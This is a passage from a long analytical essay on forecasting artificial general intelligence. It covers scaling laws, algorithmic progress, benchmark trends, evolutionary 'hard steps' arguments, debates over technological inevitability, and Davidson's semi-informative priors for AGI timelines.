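Scaling laws are the best-known reason to expect smooth improvement. They describe how a model's error in predicting text falls as developers increase computation, data and parameters. The relationship is a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the reducible error, the part that training can still remove, by the same fraction. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, that fraction is 11%, because 10^−0.05 is 0.89. Halving the reducible error would then take about a million times as much computation. Progress is therefore predictable, but steady gains require exponentially growing resources. The law also doesn't predict what a model can do at a given level of error.

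Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI compared its capability scores with the computation used for each frontier model and estimated that this requirement falls about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Genewein and colleagues report. In such estimates, the share of progress attributed to software is whatever the growth in computation doesn't explain, so it usually includes gains from better training data.

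The average rate of algorithmic progress doesn't show how many discoveries produced it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) starts from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. The paper mentions a criticism that correcting for bias might cut the total by a factor of ten, which would still leave a gain of about twofold a year.

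They then looked for the source of the gain. In small models, they removed innovations to measure each one's contribution, and the ones they tested explained less than a tenfold improvement. Combined innovations could give less than the product of their separate gains. Next they trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Extrapolating this to the largest models, they accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

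The exact share is uncertain because the extrapolation goes well beyond the models that were trained. But if the finding is right, one discovery from 2017 kept producing gains for years because its benefit increased as computing power grew. On a graph of yearly averages, this would look like a steady stream of small improvements. It also means that the measured rate depends on the algorithm used for comparison, because progress looks much faster against an LSTM than against an early transformer.

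Small steps do add up, at least when the task and the kind of model stay the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps, an average gain of about 4% a step. Even so, two of the main contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

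Reasoning models were a larger step. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that the gains in mathematics and science during 2025 came largely without larger training runs. It infers that more such techniques remain to be found and that continued improvement is more likely than a plateau. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, from late 2024, uses the same development to support the discovery view. Extended reasoning needed a new training approach as well as scale, and further obstacles might each need another. Both readings fit the facts, since the field did need a new technique and found one in time.

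### How S-curves add up to a straight line

A new method often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit, which gives an S-shaped curve. Several such curves can add up to a nearly straight line. Suppose each method adds 30 points on some capability scale over five years, with yearly gains of 2, 8, 10, 8 and 2. Researchers discover method A in year 1, B in year 3, C in year 5 and D in year 7, and then find nothing more.

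| Year | A | B | C | D | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | – | – | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | – | 14 |
| 6 | – | 8 | 8 | – | 16 |
| 7 | – | 2 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 8 | – | – | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | – | – | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | – | – | – | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |

From year 4 to year 8 the field gains about 15 points a year, although no single method improves steadily. The last discovery comes in year 7, yet the gain in year 8 is as large as in any earlier year. If researchers had found a fifth method in year 9, that year's gain would have been 14 instead of 12, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. Someone looking at the record at the end of year 8 could not tell whether researchers would find another method.

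Epoch's data look somewhat like this. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year until early 2025. If the frontier had continued at that rate, it would have reached about 144 in June 2026 instead of 162.5. The comparison is rough because developers stopped focusing on these models, but the overall rate of improvement jumped when they adopted a new method.

Growth in reinforcement learning may eventually slow. A laboratory that uses 1% of its computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount nearly a hundredfold by moving resources, but after that it can grow only as fast as the laboratory's total computation. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update gives little sign of this so far, and neither does its separate investigation of Anthropic, which The Indian Express describes in *How is Anthropic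 using AI to speed up its own development?* Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with research rather than to faster growth in training computation. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could be read as a single jump, and that the case for a faster trend depends on unreleased models.

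### Averages and missing abilities

General intelligence, by Davidson's definition, depends on a system's weakest abilities, whereas an index mostly reflects their average. If one system scores 90 on each of ten equally important abilities, and another scores 100 on nine and 0 on the tenth, both average 90, but only the first is close to being general. The average can also rise for years while one ability stays at zero.

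Real systems are uneven in this way. In METR's update, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, and early results suggest that AI systems struggle to learn from experience. These weaknesses may be temporary, but they are in judgment and learning, which a system would need for much of the work AGI is supposed to do, and the headline trends barely reflect them.

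Tests also favour tasks that are easy to grade. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that a computer could score every task in METR's original set, and that none involved working with or against other agents. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software development. METR's graph for an 80% success rate has much the same shape, with shorter horizons, so the choice of threshold affects the length of the horizons more than their rate of growth.

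Evidence from inside companies suggests a large gap between benchmark performance and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the extrapolated trends with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The benchmark gains may still be real, since real assignments are messier than test problems, but task length may not double at work when it doubles on the benchmark.

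Some tasks don't appear in the statistics because nobody would think of giving them to an AI. Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It has never faced an opponent or played with teammates and can only follow plans made in advance, but its medals make it look about to win everything. His real examples from 2024 included running a class of eight-year-olds and sorting out a team that performs badly. A reader commented that many of these tasks only required giving the AI a screen, cameras or access to the team's messages. That may be right for some of them, but we would have to let the systems try them to know. Until then, the trend contains no information about these tasks.

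### How far a trend reaches

Over a few months, extrapolating the trend is usually a better guess than predicting a sudden halt, because methods already in use have gains left in them, companies have already ordered computers, and the best systems rarely lose abilities. Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. This interval allows for errors in the scores and for models that land above or below the line, but not for the chance that the line itself will bend. That chance grows with the length of the forecast, and we can't estimate it from past scores.

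A forecast of general intelligence also needs a score that counts as general intelligence, and the index doesn't define one. If AGI corresponded to a score of 200, a rise of 14 points a year from Fable 5's 162.5 would reach it in early 2029. If it corresponded to 300, the same rise would take until 2036. Nobody has a good reason to prefer either number. METR's measure, in hours, is easier to understand, but general intelligence can't be defined by the length of software tasks a model can complete. A model could complete year-long programming projects and still be unable to judge which research question is worth asking. If the benchmarks don't test an essential ability, the score could pass 200, or even 300, without any machine having acquired it.

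## Arguments that a route exists and will be found

Some people expect AI to reach general intelligence for reasons that don't depend on capability trends. One argument is that evolution produced general intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. Another is that societies keep finding whatever technologies are within reach. If either argument works, researchers will achieve general intelligence even if large language models are a dead end.

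### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aircraft, and human brains show the same about general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set the argument out in premises, roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
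2. If evolution produced it, then producing it was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will probably build human-level AI before long.

Premise 1 alone makes a strong case that general intelligence is possible. If human thought results from physical processes in the brain, at least one physical system already has general intelligence. A critic can still deny, as Dreyfus did, that a digital computer could do what a brain does. The conclusion that engineers will succeed, and soon, also requires the other premises.

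### Why our existence is weak evidence

Evolution produced intelligence on the one planet we know well, but Shulman and Bostrom show why this doesn't make premise 2 obvious. They compare two hypotheses. The first is that a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce intelligent beings. The second is that workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces intelligent beings.

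If the second hypothesis were true and intelligence rarely evolved, the few intelligent beings in existence would still find that evolution had produced them, because there would be no one on the other planets to observe that it had failed. This is an observation selection effect, which arises when we could have observed only one outcome. Every evolved civilisation will make this observation under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation should not change our confidence in either.

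Shulman makes the point with animal sonar in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* People could have existed on a planet without bats or dolphins, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to see any. Its presence is therefore evidence that sonar is fairly easy to evolve, but the presence of human intelligence is not the same kind of evidence.

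This reasoning depends on what we should infer from our own existence, which philosophers dispute. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates 10 people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that your room is one of the first ten. On the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist. That gives tails a hundredfold advantage, which cancels the effect of the room number and makes heads and tails equally likely.

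If we apply the Self-Indication Assumption to evolution, it strongly supports premise 2, because far more beings like us would exist if intelligence evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts the assumption should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the "hard" hypothesis is false, even if all other evidence made that hypothesis a trillion trillion times more probable. The assumption also makes us certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided we gave this any chance beforehand. Some philosophers accept these results, but the results are a good reason not to base a forecast about engineering on the assumption. Without it, we have to look at the details of how evolution went.

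### Octopuses and crows

Convergent evolution is the development of the same ability in lineages that evolved independently. Evidence from it avoids much of the selection effect, because intelligence had to evolve among observers' own ancestors for them to exist, but it didn't have to evolve in other lineages.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Our common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So complex learning and tool use were probably not extremely hard to evolve from that wormlike animal.

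Shulman and Bostrom attach several reservations to this evidence:

- Crow and octopus brains might work in ways that could never scale up to human intelligence, just as the methods of chess programs didn't.
- All these animals inherited nervous systems that evolved only once, so the origin of nervous systems may have taken extraordinary luck.
- No other lineage has reached a human level. This might mean that the last stretch is very hard, but humans may also have prevented rivals from evolving by taking over the niche and driving related species to extinction.

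Convergent evolution therefore rules out the step from the first nervous systems to clever animals as the main obstacle, assuming the brains that evolved independently work enough like ours. The main obstacle could still be the origin of the nervous system or the step from clever animals to people.

### Five locks in one hour

The timing of evolution gives further clues. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that human evolution depended on a few very improbable steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he calls a step hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time". Such steps would not stand out as the ones that took longest.

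The economist Robin Hanson explained why with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to open five locks by trying combinations at random, without remembering which ones have failed. The locks have between one and five dials, each with ten numbers. The person has only an hour for all five, and we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. Hanson calculated how long each lock takes on average in the successful attempts:

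| Dials | Average time with no limit | Average time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 4½ minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

The two hardest locks take the same time in the successful attempts, although one is ten times harder than the other. A sixth period of about 14 minutes remains at the end.

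A hard lock has a tiny, nearly constant chance of opening in any given minute, so it is about as likely to open early in the hour as late. If it were the only lock, and we heard only about the times it opened within the hour, it would take about 30 minutes on average, whether it usually took 100 hours or a million years. When several hard locks have to open in turn and all open in time, they divide the hour about equally on average. A harder lock opens in time less often, but takes about as long when it does.

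Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, concluded that life's early appearance on Earth does not show that life starts easily. Even an extremely improbable origin could have come early on a planet that went on to produce observers.

The timing of human evolution limits how many hard steps there were. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through the available time. If evolution needed n hard steps and completed them all in time, the chance that it finished in the first 80% is 0.8^n. That is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty. Hundreds of hard steps would almost certainly have taken until nearly the end. By similar reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

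Shulman and Bostrom note that this method cannot detect one kind of dead end. On most planets, evolution might quickly produce a kind of nervous system that can't develop into a human-level brain, and the animals that have it might leave no room for a better kind. Those planets would never produce observers, while the timing on the other planets would look normal. Shulman and Bostrom add that similar dead ends might trap engineers, although people are better than evolution at changing to a new approach.

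### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. Researchers usually identify hard steps by looking for innovations that seem to have happened only once, such as oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, and multicellular animals. Mills and colleagues give other reasons why an innovation might look unique. Other lineages that developed it may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first lineage to succeed may also have taken the available resources and kept later ones from getting started, or changed the environment so that no other lineage could repeat its success, as happened when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

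Mills and colleagues also explain, without appealing to luck, why humans arrived so late. People can't live permanently in air with less than roughly half of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. On this account, humans couldn't evolve until the planet became suitable, and evolution then proceeded fairly predictably. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

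Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the model but agrees that environmental delays matter. He adds delays after some steps before the next can happen. If these total 1.5 billion years, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to two or three, including the origin of humans. His candidates for the earlier steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and complex cells. He accepts that the alternative, in which there were no hard steps, is defensible. Both papers suggest testing this by looking for planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life, which should be common if there were no hard steps and very rare if Watson is right.

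Most of this disagreement has little bearing on AI, because engineers don't need to invent photosynthesis or the cell. The relevant step is from clever animals to humans. Watson thinks this step was unlikely, because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues doubt this, since other species share almost every ability that seems to make us special, and our ancestors may have driven out their closest rivals.

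Even if Mills and colleagues are right, their argument offers limited reassurance, because a step that is easy in Carter's sense can still be very slow. The time allowed is more than five billion years, so a step that took 400 million years on average would count as easy.

### From evolution to engineers

Premise 3 has to fill that gap. Engineers have advantages over evolution because they can plan, use theories and discard a bad design at once, while evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Most natural selection also acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman notes that people quickly mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which evolution never produced. He therefore treats evolution's record as an upper limit on the difficulty of creating general intelligence, and expects it to be much easier for us if intelligent search is much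 faster than blind search.

But nature sometimes has resources that engineers lack. We know from the Sun that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, and physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, yet no fusion power station sells electricity. A star's own gravity holds its fuel together, and engineers have had to look for another way to confine theirs.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to copy evolution's method with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter candidate solutions and keep the best. They multiplied 10^19 insects by 10^5 neurons each, then by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. Simulating these neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. Computers were then improving tenfold every 6.7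 years, and at that rate a century of progress would only just reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

Backpropagation doesn't change parameters at random, so deep learning doesn't need to repeat evolution in this way, and the calculation doesn't show that AI is out of reach. But it does mean that the evolutionary argument depends on engineers finding a much more efficient method than evolution's. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the evidence for this must come from elsewhere. They add that anyone confident enough in engineers' ingenuity wouldn't need the argument.

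They grant premise 4, but it also assumes that engineers will work in the right place and keep their funding. Otherwise, engineers may fail to solve a moderately difficult problem. Evolution tried many lineages at once for hundreds of millions of years, which no research field can do.

### AI's own milestones

The selection effect that weakens the evidence from evolution does not apply to the history of AI, because our existence doesn't depend on whether the search for general intelligence succeeds. We would have seen Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, or fail to, whether or not anyone ever builds general intelligence, and we have also seen failures such as early machine translation. AI's successes and delays are therefore ordinary evidence. In terms of the locks, we are watching an attempt in progress without knowing whether it will succeed. How long a lock has taken to open, or has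 stayed shut, is some evidence of how hard it is, but how much we should infer from a long wait depends on a model of waiting times.

People can still choose misleading examples by remembering an approach's successes and forgetting its failures. We can correct this by looking up the failures, whereas we can't visit the planets where intelligence never evolved. The bias will get worse if the search succeeds, because histories written afterwards will follow the path that led to general intelligence, and each step may look inevitable. Older inventions already look inevitable to us, which matters for the other argument that a route will be found.

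### The technology tree

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that humanity has little control over which technologies it develops. They describe a tech tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and say this tree is "discovered, not forged". In their view, human decisions can delay technologies but will not much change which ones are developed, in what order or how. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs there.

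The case that a route to general intelligence exists and will be found starts with simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in 1937. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design. The sociologist Robert Merton called independent multiple discovery "in principle the dominant pattern" in science, and thought that it was discoveries made only once that needed explaining.

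Barnett and colleagues also cite societies that had no contact with each other, and infer from their similarities that a problem often has only one efficient solution. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, cities with street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

They apply the same pattern to language models. They use the revenue of Nvidia, which makes the chips used in AI, to estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only two years later.

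### Wheels, concrete and lost machines

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that many societies had everything they needed for a technology but never used it. His best example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas. Drago also has a commercial interest in the question, since he co-founded a company and argues for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

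Barnett and colleagues could reply that carts were not worth building in those conditions. If so, the efficient solution depended on local circumstances and would be harder to predict from the problem alone. People in Europe and western Asia were using carts by about 3500 BC, some 5,000 years before Cortés landed. The claim that everyone eventually finds the efficient solution could still be true despite a delay that long, but it would be of little use for forecasting.

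Technologies can also disappear. The Greeks built a geared machine that predicted the positions of the planets in the second century BC, and Drago says nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. Permanent loss is less likely now that researchers publish worldwide, but these cases count against the idea that invention follows promptly once the means exist.

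Drago's more general complaint is that no evidence could refute the theory. If a technology appears, it was inevitable, and if it doesn't, people can say that it wasn't important enough or that we haven't waited long enough. Barnett and colleagues say something like this about human cloning, arguing that its absence tells us little because it would take decades or longer to bring an advantage. Their theory isn't quite immune to evidence, because they specify that nobody can prevent technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. We could test this by judging a technology's advantages before we know whether it will be developed.

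Some proponents argue that a route to general intelligence will be found because the printing press, strong encryption and nuclear weapons all spread despite attempts to restrict them. But people already knew how to make a printing press when Catholic monarchs tried to control it. Cases like this are evidence that bans fail, but not that people will discover how to build something new. Large rewards give people a reason to keep looking, but they don't guarantee success. People have long wanted a cure for ageing, for example, and haven't found one.

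### Inventions that nobody made

A list of multiple discoveries includes only things that somebody discovered. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 technologies are possible in principle and ten independent teams look for each one. Sixty are easy, and each team has a 50% chance of finding any given one. The other 40 are hard, and each team's chance is 0.1%.

About 59 of the 60 easy technologies will each be found by at least two teams. Each of the 40 hard ones has only about a 1% chance of being discovered by anyone, so on average fewer than one of them will be found. A historian who lists the inventions will see that about 98% were multiple discoveries and may conclude that invention is nearly automatic, even though 40% of the possible technologies were almost out of reach. Merton's observation could therefore be completely correct without showing whether general intelligence is one of the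 easy technologies or one of the hard ones.

Hall and Héroult independently found the aluminium process within a year of each other, so its discovery probably didn't need extraordinary luck. Multiple discovery is good evidence about inventions like this one, but not about general intelligence, which nobody has yet built. The argument from octopuses and crows has a similar limit, since it supports a conclusion about abilities that evolved several times but not about one that evolved once.

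The GPT-4 example has a related weakness. Barnett and colleagues measure the wait from when enough computing power existed, but they know how much was enough only because they know which method GPT-4 used. OpenAI already had the transformer and had trained smaller models the same way. The two-year gap therefore shows how quickly companies scale up a method that works once they can afford to. If general intelligence needs a method that nobody has found, we can't tell whether its prerequisites are already in place and the wait has begun.

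In AI, backpropagation was slow to be discovered and slow to be adopted. It rests on a rule of calculus that mathematicians have known since the seventeenth century. Several people found versions of the method independently, including Paul Werbos in the early 1970s, which fits Merton's pattern. But most neural-network researchers took it up only after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed what it could do. Researchers' failure to notice a good idea explains only part of the delay, because computers were too slow for large networks during much of that time.

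### Same destination, different routes

Barnett and colleagues claim that the order and manner of development are fixed as well as the result, which is a stronger claim than they need. Their evidence mostly concerns results. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, but on different materials and with different kinds of script. They mention that vertebrates and octopuses independently evolved camera-like eyes. Insects, however, see well enough with compound eyes, which are built differently. Aircraft fly without flapping, so even when an ability already exists in nature, the method of achieving it is not fixed.

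Optimists about general intelligence need only one route to work, while a critic who wants to show that the goal is unreachable has to rule out every route.

Convergence between isolated societies gives less support to the expectation that a particular approach will succeed or that general intelligence will arrive early. If there are several routes, researchers may spend decades on a slow one, or on one that doesn't reach the goal. Convergence is also reassuring only because the societies searched separately. Today's AI laboratories read the same papers, hire from one another and buy similar chips. When several of them reach the same result within months, their findings are not independent in the way that those of the Aztecs and the Spanish were. If the laboratories share a mistaken assumption, they may all miss the same alternative, and the field can become locked in to its first successful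 approach.

Drago argues that individual choices have brought general intelligence decades closer. Google chose to publish its work on the transformer, donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. We can't test his estimate, and other companies might have made similar choices soon afterwards. If he is even partly right, the date depends on decisions as well as on the tech tree, but his examples don't show that different decisions could have prevented general intelligence altogether.

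### Could successful science have gone otherwise?

Philosophers of science have a similar debate about knowledge. Andrew Pickering, a historian of physics, argued in *Constructing Quarks* (1984) that physicists could have developed an equally successful physics without quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. In a 2000 article, "How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?", the philosopher Ian Hacking asked more generally whether, if some scientific results are correct, any other successful investigation of the same subject would have reached equivalent ones. Inevitabilists answer yes, because the world constrains what works, while contingentists answer no. Hacking deliberately left the question open.

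Inevitabilists often challenge contingentists to produce an alternative science that is as good as ours. Léna Soler, a philosopher who edited the collection *Science as It Could Have Been* (2015) with Pickering and Emiliano Trizio, argues there that contingentists need not accept this challenge. Meeting it would be hard, because a rival physics would need its own instruments, training and generations of researchers. The lack of one may therefore show only that nobody funded it. Similarly, a neglected AI approach with a few dozen researchers will look worse than deep learning even if it has more potential.

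Contingentists can cite some actual cases, including one from quantum mechanics. In 1952 David Bohm published a version of the theory in which particles always have definite positions. It makes the same predictions as the standard version wherever physicists can compare them, but most physicists learned the standard version. Louis de Broglie had presented a similar idea in 1927, and the philosopher James Cushing argued that this approach could have become the standard view if events had gone differently. An inevitabilist can answer that two theories with the same predictions are hardly different results, so the dispute partly depends on what counts as the same result.

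Hacking's question concerns only what *successful* investigations would find. Someone can believe that any successful physics would have discovered quarks and still think that people might never have developed physics. Similarly, every successful route could lead to much the same kind of general intelligence even if nobody ever completes one.

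## Forecasting an unknown number of discoveries

Even if a route to general intelligence exists, nobody knows how many discoveries it still requires or how long each will take. Forecasters can still estimate the chance of success by treating each year of research as an attempt and asking how much past failures should lower their expectations. Their estimates depend heavily on what they assume before counting any failures.

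### Sixty-four years without success

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also applies to an event that has never happened. Suppose each year of AI research has the same chance p of producing AGI, but we don't know p and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1), which is a half for one failure and a third for two.

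Davidson counted 64 years without AGI between the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and 2020. On Laplace's assumption, the chance of 64 such years in a row is 1/65 and the chance of 80 is 1/81. Given that 64 have already happened, the chance of 16 more is 65/81, or 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The rule also implies that a project that has failed for 64 years has an even chance of failing for another 65. People often reason this way, expecting something to last about as much longer as it has lasted so far. Davidson distrusts this reasoning. For example, a month-old building will probably stand for much more than another month, because we know how long buildings usually last.

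Laplace's rule leaves out this kind of knowledge. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the research would have changed.

### A lower starting point

Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four inputs. These are the date at which to start counting, what counts as an attempt, the chance that the first attempt succeeds, and how firmly to hold to that chance as failures accumulate. He expresses the firmness as a number of "virtual successes", imaginary successes that the forecaster adds to the real record. If the first attempt has a chance of 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the next attempt has a chance of

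1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) shows the effect of v, the number of virtual successes, when the chance of success on the first trial is 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

For AGI, Davidson preferred a first-year chance of 1/300 and one virtual success. He based the 1/300 on how long it had taken to reach comparable goals, including ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. The chance of n years without AGI is then 299/(299 + n). For the 64 years to 2020 this is 82%, so we should have expected no AGI by then. The chance of 16 more years without it is 363/379, or 96%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

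The drop from 20% to 4% comes entirely from the starting assumption. The 64 failures lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that past failure is not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. Within his framework, anyone whose estimate is well below 5% must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

But the result then depends mostly on which past projects the forecaster considers comparable, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Davidson favoured first-year chances between 1/1000 and 1/100, which give a 1.5% to 9% chance by 2036.

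Another drawback of counting calendar years is that it treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same as 2020. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research as an attempt. He estimated that this total was growing by 11% a year, against about 4% in a typical field, so AI researchers were making more attempts per year than researchers in a typical field. This raised his central estimate to 8%.

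Counting increases in the computation used to train the largest systems raised the estimate to 15%. Part of that rise came from versions in which the count begins only when researchers could afford about as much computation as a human brain performs. If AGI was out of reach on earlier computers, we can't infer anything about its difficulty from the early failures. Papert had similarly objected to judging AI by the small machines of its first decade.

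All these versions predict that AGI will arrive eventually if the attempts never stop. Davidson allows for the possibility that it won't by starting his central case with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. Each failure raises this figure. With a first-year chance of success of 1/300 if AGI is possible, 64 failures raise it only to 12%. The increase is much larger for someone who expected quick success. If we start with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and a 1/10 chance of success in the first year if it is possible, the same 64 failures raise the chance that it is impossible to 67%.

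Weighing these versions together, Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI did not arrive by 2025. He published these figures in March 2021, and they are now mainly of historical interest.

The model leaves out how far AI has come, so progress since 2021 would change its answer only through the growth of research and computation. Open Philanthropy, which published the report, seems to have expected AGI sooner than the model predicted. A participant in the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that in about 2020 Open Philanthropy's view amounted to a median of roughly 30 years until AGI, and that Davidson's report implied a significantly longer wait.

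### What the reviewers disputed

The simple model implies that AGI was most likely to arrive in the first year of research, which is plainly wrong, since too much of the groundwork was missing for anyone to have built it in 1957. Davidson discussed this objection in his reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He accepts that research isn't a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. But he argues that a more realistic model would change the estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided it started from the same assumption about how hard AGI is.

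A reader's comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* goes further and calls the approach useless, because research has no clear first attempt to which anyone could assign a probability. But a first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years, and we can judge whether that is reasonable without identifying a first attempt. It is harder to judge whether we have good grounds for choosing 299 years instead of 50 or 2,000.

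Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, wrote that in an ideal mathematical paper, readers who trust the author can learn the assumptions and conclusions from the opening pages, but in other papers they have to dig for them. Davidson's summary identifies the first-year chance as the most important input, but readers have to go much further into a very long report to see how he chose it.

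A single probability also can't show how much evidence it is based on. We would give heads a 50% chance for a coin we know to be fair and for a bent coin we have never tossed, but ten heads in a row should change our estimate only for the bent one. For the same reason, Davidson's range of 1% to 18% is more informative than his 8%.

### Several discoveries in a row

The number of missing discoveries matters at least as much as how hard each one is. Suppose a discovery is equally likely to come at any moment and takes ten years on average. The chance that it comes within ten years is 1 − e^−1, or 63%. This is more than half because a few very long waits raise the average.

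Now suppose general intelligence needs several such discoveries in sequence, and work on each can begin only after the previous one is made. The discoveries then arrive at an average rate of one per decade. The chance of making none in a decade is 37%, exactly one is also 37%, and exactly two is 18%. Researchers therefore have a 26% chance of succeeding within the decade if they need two discoveries, and an 8% chance if they need three.

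The odds are better if researchers can work on all three discoveries at once. Each then has a 63% chance of arriving within the decade, and the chance that all three arrive is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25%.

| Discoveries still needed | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 86% | 10 years |
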